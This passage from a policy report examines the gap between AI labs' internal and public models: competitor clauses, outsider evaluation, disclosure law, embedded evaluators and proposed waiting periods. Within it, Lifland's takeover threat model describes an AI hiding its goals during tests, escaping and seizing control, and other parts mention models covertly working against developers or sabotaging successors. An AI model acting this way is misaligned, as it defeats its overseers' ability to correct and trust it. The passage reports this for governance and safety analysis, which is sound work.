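- The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
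- OpenAI must announce the change publicly.
- Its safeguards must stay more protective than the other developer's, and it must share information to support that claim.

The clause drew criticism when OpenAI introduced it (Fortune, 2025). It still seemed to be in force in September 2026, although OpenAI had promised in August to revise the framework. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published on 1 September, rates Astra's hacking ability "Critical", the highest level, and links to the April 2025 version of the framework. OpenAI's August post describes stricter safeguards for Astra, including monitoring that uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it checks, and doesn't mention loosening any safeguards because of a rival.

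Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), updated in April, has a looser version. When Google decides whether a model's remaining risk of misuse is acceptable, it can consider what is already public. Google reasons that if similar models have few safeguards, its own release probably adds little risk. The passage doesn't require Google to announce that it has relied on this argument or to stay more protective than the rival. The passage applies to models that outsiders might misuse. Google's corresponding test of safeguards for models that could automate AI research doesn't list rivals' models as a factor.

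Anthropic's clause covers delays to development as well as to release. The company's original policy committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time, but it dropped that commitment in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's main argument was that a careful lab that slowed down alone would fall behind less careful ones. PC Gamer reported that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

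Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, contains a narrower promise. If Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if progress doubles, plausibly because of automated research, and seems likely to accelerate further.

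METR's October estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled suggests that this threshold may be close. But with OpenAI so near, Anthropic would have trouble showing that no competitor was about to reach it. Anthropic also promises to match its competitors' safety measures if it has strong evidence that all those with such models can contain the risk. If some competitors are close behind and careless, neither promise requires a delay, though Anthropic writes that it would still strongly consider pausing.

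These clauses make a safety-based delay easier to end once rivals catch up. An open-weight model would be an especially clear trigger for OpenAI's or Google's clause, because anyone who downloads the model can remove its safeguards. Open-weight developers could therefore weaken the labs' safety reasons for withholding models, as well as their commercial ones.

### What could remove the check

A lab with a large lead could stop releasing models for as long as the lead lasted, because no rival would have anything comparable to sell. Most past leads were short, but a lab could hold its lead for longer if its private model sped up its research enough.

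Labs could also agree to hold back their models. The two-lab example shows why they might want to and why the agreement might fail. A secret deal not to sell would risk action by competition authorities, while an open agreement on safety would need a way to check what each lab was doing. The open agreement would also have to include Moonshot and the other Chinese developers, or their releases would keep pressuring the other labs to release.

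A government can impose restraint that labs could not sustain alone. If officials delayed the release of every American lab's best model for the same period, no American lab would lose customers to another by waiting. Chinese models would still be available unless the US government restricted those too, which it has considered. Interconnects quotes an Axios report that the Commerce Department discussed putting several Chinese labs on a trade blacklist in 2025. The White House also considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Either measure would have left American customers with fewer alternatives if a lab withheld its best model.

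Secrecy also removes some of the pressure to release. Customers won't demand a better model if they have never heard of it, and investors won't ask why it isn't earning money. But both will notice if a rival starts selling a better model. Secrecy therefore protects a lab from competition only while its rivals also hold back their best models, and any of them can try to win the whole market by releasing first.

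## What can outsiders learn about models that are never released?

How long a lab can hide its lead depends on how much outsiders can learn about a model they can't use.

Once a model is released, anyone can test it, find its faults, compare it with older models and use its release date to work out how long followers take to match it. If the model stays inside the lab, outsiders have no independent scores and no release date. They rely on what the lab publishes, what its employees reveal, what the model produces and what a few invited evaluators are allowed to report.

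### Testing Fable 5

Independent testers had trouble evaluating even Fable 5, a model on general sale, because its classifiers refused some of their questions or sent them to Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026), an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that testers using Anthropic's own apps had to search a separate log to find out which model had answered. Testers using the API could either count a refusal as a failure or let Opus 4.8 try the question.

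That choice hardly affected overall scores, but it greatly changed scores in some subjects. Fable 5 scored 75.14% on the general index of Vals AI, a testing company, with Opus 4.8's help and 74.92% without it. On GPQA Diamond, a science test, removing that help lowered Fable 5's score from 93.18% to 55.56% and its rank from second to 94th. Opus 4.8 had apparently supplied correct answers to about 38% of the questions after Fable 5 refused them.

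On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, slightly less than GPT-5.5's 23.8%. But the tasks that Fable 5's safeguards did not affect may have been easier or harder than the rest. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test, declined to run its verified evaluation because Anthropic would have kept the foundation's secret questions for 30 days.

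Outsiders could therefore still date Fable 5's general ability fairly well, but most could learn little about what the underlying model could do in biology or hacking. Only selected testers, such as AISI, could try Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic can also adjust its classifiers at any time, so a published score may go out of date even without a new model.

### Risk reports and labs' own measurements

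Outsiders know about Model 2 only because Anthropic described it in a risk report. But the lab chooses the evidence in such a report, and that evidence can be weak. By February 2026, Anthropic's models were scoring near the maximum on most of the company's tests of autonomous work. Anthropic's risk report that month relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

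In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's original report did not adequately support its conclusion that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a no. METR still accepted the conclusion, partly because of its own tests and partly because Opus 4.6 was on sale and nobody had reported it automating research in any key field. Outsiders would have no such public experience to make up for a weak report on a model that was never released.

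The public version of Anthropic's August report sounded more certain than the company was. In it, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than 2x. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version that METR read, where Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2x and called a figure above 2x plausible. The public version was still defensible, because Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low.

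METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research by 15 July. METR published the review on 5 November, 113 days later.

Even a frank lab may not know exactly how good its model is. In the August report, as quoted by Axios, Anthropic wrote that it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments because its most concrete tests no longer showed improvements.

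Labs' own measurements of progress are most useful when they include private models. Mowshowitz writes that adding recent internal models raised the estimate of Anthropic's speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. But outsiders can't rerun those tests, and the lab decides which results to publish.

### Leaks and employees

The public learned about Mythos from a leaked draft of Anthropic's announcement, 30 days after staff got Mythos Preview and 12 days before the company planned to disclose it. Such leaks are accidental, so outsiders can't rely on them. Leaks can also mislead, as the dispute over Claude 3.5 Opus shows, and a source's description of a private model as "far more powerful" can't be converted into a lag in months.

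Named employees are easier to hold to account, but many own shares in their company and gain if investors believe it is ahead. Those who want AI development to slow down may also have a reason to emphasise how fast it is going. A company's statements in a stock-market prospectus are more trustworthy, because investors can sue over false ones, but the company needn't disclose there when staff first used a model.

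### Proofs and other results

Outsiders can learn what an unreleased model is able to do from the work it produces. In November 2026, an unreleased model helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. A month earlier, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted two standard assumptions in computer science. Vassilevska Williams wrote in a note that an internal Anthropic model had produced the proof, which she and Alman then simplified and strengthened.

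One of the refuted assumptions was the 3SUM hypothesis. The 3SUM problem is to determine whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. Known methods took about n² steps, and the hypothesis was that no method could lower the exponent below 2. The new method lowers it to 1.9992. For a list of a million numbers, that would save only about 1% of the steps, even ignoring overheads. The result is important evidence about the model because experts had tried and failed to find any such method.

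Experts can check an unreleased model's proof without trusting the lab, which makes it better evidence than a score the lab reports. If the lab publishes the proof on date R, and an open-weight model first produces work of similar difficulty on date O, the open-weight model is at least O − R behind. The actual lag is longer, because the lab's staff had the capability before date R, possibly long before. Researchers can't use the same problem to measure the lag, because later models will have trained on the published proof.

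A proof leaves a lot hidden, including how many times the lab tried. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. Outsiders see the success but not the failures, the cost or all the help people gave. They also can't infer from the success how much the model speeds up AI research, where ideas need expensive experiments and nobody can verify an answer as cleanly as a proof.

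The cryptographic findings of 5 December are much harder to judge. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), the two companies announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods, so outsiders had to judge the findings by how informed people responded. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (2026), and both companies brought forward their own move to newer cryptography.

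The announcement contains a clue about the lead. Because the companies made their findings separately, neither seems to have been very far ahead of the other in this field, though the two sets of findings may differ in importance.

### What the law requires

In August 2025, AI Frontiers wrote that American policymakers were "flying blind" about the abilities emerging inside labs. A month later, California passed SB 53, which covers internal use in some of its clauses:

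- Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from internal use. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes that they may redact it to protect trade secrets and security.
- A developer must publish a report before it makes a new frontier model available to third parties, as Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) explains.
- Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The California Legislature's analysis of the bill sets the schedule at every three months, or another reasonable interval.
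- Developers must report critical safety incidents. From 2027, the office must produce a yearly report that combines and anonymises them.

A limited release like Mythos Preview's seems to require a public report, but a model that stays inside the lab does not. The state receives summaries on internal use, but the public can't request them because the California Legislature exempted them from the state's public records law.

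SB 53 also concerns danger, not competitive position. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, the definition of catastrophic risk covers a model's development, storage, use or deployment, so it includes risks from models kept internal. But the harm must be very large, such as the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. A model could double a lab's research speed and not appear in any summary if the lab saw no such risk in it.

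New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operating in the state, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, from the law firm Wiley. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the act's requirements for frameworks and public reports match California's. A developer that reports a critical safety incident must state whether internal use was involved. The deadline for reporting an incident is 72 hours, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The final version dropped outside audits and whistleblower protections, two measures that could have given outsiders more information about private models. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, and IRMI notes that private citizens have no right to sue under it.

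The European Union's AI Act applies mainly to models that a company has put on the EU market. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Recital 97, which explains the law's intent, excludes some models that a company uses purely for internal processes, but adds that models with systemic risk should always meet the relevant obligations. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the Act's training-compute threshold for systemic risk. It isn't clear how far these rules apply to a model that the lab never sells.

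The EU's voluntary code of practice describes one way to comply. Developers that sign it agree to assess serious risks throughout a model's life, but their detailed report on a model isn't due until the model goes on the market. The report goes to the EU's AI Office. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) contrasts this with California, where developers must post their reports publicly.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September, may also lead to audits. To carry it out, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so it's too early to know whether the audits will cover unreleased models in any depth.

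### Does "deployment" include internal use?

Many AI laws impose duties on companies that "deploy" a model, so whether those duties apply to a lab that only uses a model internally depends on how the word is defined. In April 2025, Stix and colleagues, most of whom worked at the safety organisation Apollo Research, examined more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts from the United States and the EU. In most of them, the word could cover more than a public or commercial release, and a few definitions explicitly included internal use.

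Some existing wording could be read to cover private models, so regulators could apply it without a new law. But that reading is not established, and a lab would have a strong reason to contest it in court. Some of the texts were also only proposals. SB 53, which came later, took a narrower approach. It ties its public report to third-party access and deals with internal use in separate clauses.

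### Evaluators inside the labs

Labs have begun to let outside evaluators study their private models. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. They also shared information about the pace of their progress. Each company then approved which non-public facts METR could publish. METR designed the exercise to be repeated at intervals rather than at each release, so it can cover models that may never be released.

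Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, held some 15 interviews at Anthropic and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. Anthropic said it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. The six METR employees use company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) notes that Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require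 certain redactions.

In its November study of research speed, METR could publish its main conclusions freely but had to redact most of the key evidence, though it could describe which topics were missing. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment on points where other experts might have disagreed.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can develop safety standards while depending on opaque judgments, because labs don't yet make standard claims about risk that an auditor could simply confirm or reject.

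OpenAI's programme is narrower. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September to give outside evaluators employee-level access. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations with more limited access. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the organisations to delay publication. The details below come from the assessors' announcements and from the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

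| Assessor | Work at OpenAI | Important limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Six people spend four months checking whether models covertly work against their developers | Can publish what employees say only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| Goodfire | Studies models' internal workings to monitor and debug training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |
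| METR | Looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | First phase covers only that run |
| Transluce | Spends six weeks reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests | Can't publish results about internal-only models |

According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce's staff will use at least one internal-only model, but its public report will cover only released ones. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full version. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access, although Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

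NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes safety researchers who say the programme falls far short of Altman's promise. Within three weeks, Apollo Research and OpenAI were in dispute over the scope of Apollo's work. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had described work across training, testing and internal deployment. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said in early December that OpenAI had reduced this to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called that a mischaracterisation. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that the limits might leave Apollo unable to reach a finding.

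Apollo's right to discuss the limits of its work lets the public learn about the dispute before the pilot ends. But the four assessments concern alignment and safeguards, and none is designed to measure how far ahead OpenAI is or how much its private models speed up its research.

*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei has proposed legally requiring embedded evaluators with employee-like access. Until such a law exists, a lab can decide which evaluators to admit and what they may see.

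### What the public, governments and rivals could miss

A stronger model could exist for about a month before the public learns of it, as happened with Mythos, or stay unknown indefinitely if the lab publishes nothing and nobody leaks. The public may not learn how good the model is until something equally capable goes on sale, which took 105 days for most of Mythos Preview's abilities. The 113 days between Anthropic's July models and METR's review of them are a rough guide to how long a research speed-up can go unconfirmed. If the speed-up doubled the lab's pace, it would make more than seven months of ordinary progress in that time.

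Governments can learn about unreleased models sooner than the public, but mostly when a lab wants them to. Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about their cryptographic findings before telling the public. California may wait three months or more for a summary of internal risks, and the summary need not mention research speed. The August federal framework covers models before release, so a lab with no plan to release a model may have nothing to submit. Officials have stronger powers that they haven't used. Mowshowitz wants Congress to follow journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion and subpoena Anthropic for the full evidence behind METR's study.

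Rivals probably hear that a private model exists before the public does, because researchers change jobs and talk to one another. They can also judge better than the public what it took to produce a published proof. They are most likely to miss how much the model speeds up research and which methods made that possible, since labs redact those details specifically to keep them from competitors. Rivals could remain unsure of both until they build a comparable model and measure its effect on their own work.

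## Should the gap between internal and public models be limited?

A lab can narrow the gap by releasing a model sooner or by making its own staff wait longer to use it. For most of 2026, Anthropic and the US government delayed releases while Anthropic's staff kept using the models, which widened the gap. By the end of November, Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models and delayed full internal use of one, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). People disagree about whether internal or public use is more dangerous and about who should have to wait.

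### Lifland's case against delaying only the release

In mid-2026 Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, argued in *Beware delaying public deployment* that a lab should not delay a model's release unless it also slows development and internal use. He worries mainly about a takeover by an AI that has goals nobody chose or that serves a small group. In his simplified account, a lab uses an AI internally to build a more capable one. The lab then releases the more capable AI, which takes over if it can and wants to.

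Lifland thinks that testing models just before release is too late, even though the takeover happens afterward, because the AI that did the research has already shaped its successor's goals. A successor able to take over could probably also hide its goals during tests, win the political fight over its own release, or escape. Competition would push the lab to release it anyway.

Delaying public release also has drawbacks. People outside the lab have less time to understand what AI can do, safety researchers go without better tools, and fewer people have access to the strongest AI. Lifland thinks limiting access to selected partners, as in Project Glasswing, loses most of the benefit of a full release.

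Lifland considers faster AI research by others "plausibly the biggest downside" of releasing a model, because it makes powerful AI arrive sooner and shrinks the leader's lead. He accepts that withholding a model can protect a lead, but guesses that the benefits of release are greater. He doesn't put numbers on either side and says he is far from confident.

He also accepts that delaying releases might be a useful first step towards delaying internal use. But many rules delay only releases. California's SB 53, for example, requires a public report before release. Internal models rarely harm anyone directly, so legal liability may also delay their release without slowing the research. Mowshowitz and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, want to keep liability as a supplement to regulation.

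### Misuse and time for defenders

The clearest benefit of withholding a model is protection against hackers. Even *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026), which argues that nobody should build superhuman AI, describes Project Glasswing as an attempt to forestall a cybersecurity crisis. The project's partners lose their head start over attackers when someone publishes the weights of a comparable model. Open-weight models were four to seven months behind at hacking in 2026, so defenders gain months at most.

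Lifland's answer depends on how far ahead he looks. Over weeks or months, he agrees that withholding models reduces misuse. Over one to five years he is unsure, because gradual releases teach people about the risks and let many more defenders use the models. In the longer run he thinks withholding probably does harm. If the worst weapons come from technologies that superintelligent AI has yet to invent, how well society has handled AI in general will matter more than whether it fixed particular flaws early.

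He also considers a policy of never letting public models reach the frontier, so that defenders always have better tools than attackers. This would cost a great deal of revenue and leave society badly prepared if a much stronger model suddenly became public. Biological weapons may be a different case because they are harder to defend against, but a public model can refuse dangerous requests without hindering defenders much. That is a reason to block particular uses instead of withholding the whole model.

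Lifland tentatively thought Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it, because the model posed no significant risk of a global catastrophe. That is a very high bar for delay. A wave of break-ins at hospitals or banks would be far less serious than a global catastrophe but could still justify waiting a few weeks for better safeguards.

### Patel's 90-day rule

On 2 December 2026, Patel proposed that no lab use a model to build its successor until the public has had access to that model for at least 90 days. Labs would not have to release every model and could take time to build safeguards. The public version could refuse to help with frontier AI research. Under this rule, selling Fable would have been enough to let Anthropic use Mythos for research.

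Brinton's forum post from the week before, *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe*, proposed that labs use only publicly released models for research. Brinton measured the gap between Anthropic's internal and public models from late February to late September. It averaged about 5 points on Anthropic's capabilities index, or roughly two to three months of progress.

Patel answers the misuse objection by arguing that if a lab's monitors can't catch a customer making a bioweapon, they can't be trusted to catch AI agents sabotaging the next model. He compares keeping a model internal because of misuse risk to leaving a dangerous dog at home with a baby because it can't be trusted in the park. In his view, the problems a lab must solve before a public release are a subset of those it must solve before letting a model build its successor.

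This argument is convincing for a model that the lab doubts it can control, which is what many employees feared in November, but less so for misuse by customers, Anthropic's main worry about Mythos Preview. A perfectly obedient model could be dangerous if millions of strangers used it and still be fairly safe with a few thousand vetted employees. The lab's own engineers can therefore use the model safely before the lab is able to stop every jailbreak by anonymous users.

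AdamYedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, found most of Patel's essay persuasive but doubted that a period of public use without problems would show that a model was safe for research. Customers would also be testing a version with more safeguards than the one the staff used.

Under Patel's rule, a leading lab would lose much of its advantage. A developer that the law didn't cover, such as Moonshot, could use the public model for research 90 days before the lab that built it could. Patel would let labs block requests for help with research, but rivals could still get help with general programming, and some could probably distill the model despite the lab's defences. He thinks one benefit of the rule would be less racing. Brinton thinks that under a similar rule, labs would keep most of their revenue and the United States would stay ahead of China.

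### Concentration of power

Supporters of open-weight models object to withholding because it lets a few companies and governments decide who may use the best AI. Every customer lost access to Fable 5 after the June export order, but nobody can switch off a model that people have already downloaded. Jeremy Howard's complaint that Anthropic hindered others from doing research it was doing itself applies even more to a model that nobody outside the company can use.

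The usual objection to releasing models is that nobody can recall published weights if a model turns out to be dangerous. Releasing a model may also spread power less than it seems, because people need chips to run it. Parrack estimates in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. Even if both countries had equally good models, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers.

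Lifland's and Patel's proposals would only partly satisfy these critics. If Anthropic sold every model on the day its staff got it, the public would know what the company had, but Anthropic could still refuse customers or change the terms. Only published weights or several competing suppliers would remove dependence on the company.

### Would a lab spend its lead on safety?

A lab that is far ahead can slow down without losing first place, so a longer lead could in principle give it more time for safety research. Withholding models from the public could also free chips for that research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a regulator who decides how a lab divides its chips between customers, safety research and capability research. In the model, if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, moving chips from customers to safety research early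 on cuts it to 51%, and if the chance is 25%, the same move cuts it to 14%. Taking chips from capability research as well lowers the risk by at most about one more percentage point.

These figures depend on assumptions about the productivity of safety research, and nobody knows how productive it is. The model also relies on a regulator to ensure that the chips are used for safety research. A lab acting alone could use them to speed up its next model instead.

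Anthropic has given up some of its lead to work on safety. Amodei announced on 30 November that the company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It used the time to fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and also moved more than 100 staff to safety work, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*.

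But Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). A lab that considers six weeks a large sacrifice is unlikely to give up a year unless its lead grows a lot. The delay may also have done little to postpone dangerous capabilities, because other research continued. Lifland and his colleagues estimate that it postpones them by only two or three days, though they think the true figure is slightly higher.

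The lead is also worth much less if others can steal it. Parrack argues that China could wipe out much or all of America's lead by distilling models, stealing weights or copying research secrets, and that frontier labs aren't on track to protect themselves against a government. Improving security is therefore a good first use of any time a lab gains.

Parrack thinks America's advantage in chips is more dependable than its lead of a few months in research. He estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much computing power as a Chinese one, which makes its research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally capable. The square-root formula that Cotra applied to Anthropic gives the same result (√3.5 ≈ 1.9). If he is right, American labs could slow down for safety and still keep pace with China without hiding their models.

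### Amodei's waiting period

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law that would make a lab wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using its own significantly more capable new model to improve future frontier models. A government agency could later lengthen the wait substantially. Amodei also wants the government to be able to block internal training and use, as well as public releases, when the risk is unacceptable.

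Anthropic will on its own try a 14-day version of the wait. It applies to each model that advances the frontier, and only to research on making future models more capable. Neither version requires the lab to release the model or tell the public about it.

Months earlier, the AI Futures Project had suggested a stricter limit in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which would let labs use only models that had finished training perhaps nine months before. The table applies each rule to Mythos Preview. It assumes that the wait started on 24 February, when Anthropic's staff got the model, and that Fable 5 still went on sale on 9 June and counted as Mythos Preview's public release. It ignores the June suspension.

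| Rule | First use for AI research | Compared with Fable 5's release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No limit | 24 February | 105 days before |
| Anthropic's 14 days | 10 March | 91 days before |
| Amodei's 60 days | 25 April | 45 days before |
| Amodei's 90 days | 25 May | 15 days before |
| Patel's 90 days on sale | 7 September | 90 days after |
| Nine months after training | 24 November | 168 days after |

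A 90-day wait would have removed most of the head start that Anthropic's researchers had over its customers. A nine-month wait would have removed all of it, since an open-weight model had probably reached the same general level by early November. Under Patel's rule, Anthropic would have lost a day of research with the model for every extra day before release, so it would probably have released the model sooner.

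### Criticism of the waiting period

The AI Futures Project likes the idea but thinks the wait is too short. Lifland and his colleagues estimate that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. If Anthropic kept its 14-day wait throughout a takeoff, the delays would be about two and four weeks, respectively. These are the middle values of very wide ranges. For the longer wait, they generously assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

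Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers keep working during the wait with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Suppose a new model makes research 10% faster than the old one. In a 60-day wait, the lab still does work that would have taken about 55 days with the new model, so it loses only five or six days. If the new model makes research 50% faster, the lab loses 20 days.

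In his September essay, Amodei argued that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. By these estimates, his initial waiting period would be much shorter than that, though the agency could extend it.

The mathematician Olle Häggström is much harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). He supposes that Anthropic is six generations of Claude away from losing control, and that nothing happens during each wait. Even then, 14 days per generation adds up to only 84 days. He objects most strongly to Amodei's refusal to adopt the longer wait unless competitors must do the same. He thinks a company that might destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its rivals do.

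In reply to the general case for stopping AI development, Amodei argues that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He believes that Anthropic can get other labs to copy its safety practices by setting an example, and that this works best if Anthropic is in the lead, though he concedes that a lab in second place can still do it. Mowshowitz answers that Anthropic also draws those labs into a faster race towards superintelligence. Lifland and his colleagues would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China, because they think making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than America's lead.

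### Limiting research instead of models

Governments could also limit how many chips a lab uses for research, regardless of which models it has. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that capping capability research at 15% of a lab's computing power from January 2027 would delay a takeoff by a year. Labs would use the rest to serve customers and do safety research. This would be a drastic change for Anthropic, which uses more than 70% of its computing power for training, experiments and its own use of Claude, according to an estimate in an investor letter that Patel cites.

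A cap on AI R&D compute would leave labs with more computing capacity to sell, which removes one reason to withhold a model. The think tank IFP favours a conditional version, in which labs would have incentives to shift resources to customers or safety only after automated research passed a risk threshold. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026), the AI Futures Project rates caps as about as good as waiting periods, or slightly better. It would ideally use both, since a cap works immediately and a waiting period helps more over time.

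Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI has suggested common limits based partly on perplexity, another way of expressing pretraining loss. Labs would agree not to train models beyond the limit until they were better at understanding and monitoring AI. This would hold back internal and public models equally. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) support the idea in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* but think labs could cheat. For example, a lab could build a very capable model that never used the letter Z and so predicted ordinary text badly.

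The table compares the main proposals, assuming they bind American labs but not Chinese ones. A slower leader gives followers less to distill or steal, so they would probably slow down somewhat too, and their lag would shrink by less than the leader's delay.

| Rule | Follower lag | What the public learns | Lab's revenue | How to check it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delay the release only | Grows if the model speeds up the lab's research | Less, and later | Falls until release | Anyone can see whether the model is on sale |
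| 90 days on sale before research use | Shrinks, as rivals get the model before the lab's researchers can use it | Most, because anyone can test the model | Arrives sooner | The release date is public, but research use needs an audit |
| Wait 60 to 90 days | Shrinks, perhaps by a few months over a takeoff | Little more than now | Changes little | Auditors check when staff start using each model |
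| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Shrinks by weeks at most | Little more than now | Changes little | The same, if Anthropic allows it |
| Cap research at 15% of computing power | Shrinks, perhaps by many months | How the lab uses its chips | Rises if customers buy the extra capacity | Auditors check records of computing use |

Moonshot's best open-weight model was about three months behind in early December, so a delay of a few months that applied only to American labs could let it catch up. Lifland and his colleagues would accept some of that risk to gain time for an international deal.

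### Checking that labs comply

In June, Anthropic suggested a global way to slow AI and said that labs would need to show credibly that they had slowed down. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he didn't think the suggestion was genuine. With reliable checks, governments would not have to judge whether the company was sincere.

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, describes how to check a waiting period. The lab sends an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the model's exact weights, and may then use the model only for safety testing until the wait is over. If the lab changes the weights, the fingerprint no longer matches. An auditor could approve early use in an emergency, such as replacing a model that was already causing harm.

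If a rule covered only models "significantly" better than the one before, a lab could avoid it by making many small improvements. To prevent this, annawang would compare each new version with the last model to complete its wait, so that the small improvements would eventually add up and trigger a new wait.

A fingerprint can't show whether staff secretly used the model in the meantime. To check this, an auditor needs records of what the lab's chips were doing. On a website with the same title as their post, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that labs log every job, including the model used, the person or agent responsible and the chip time. The lab would publish totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them.

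Dean and Larsen admit that their basic method could not stop a lab determined to cheat, which could run research on chips outside the audit or label capability research as something else. They think extra checks could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the lab's computing power, a lab with a 15% cap could really be using 21%.

Checks between countries would be harder, but *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that many agreements could work without speculative new technology. Some would need only existing hardware, while others would need large investments in monitoring equipment.
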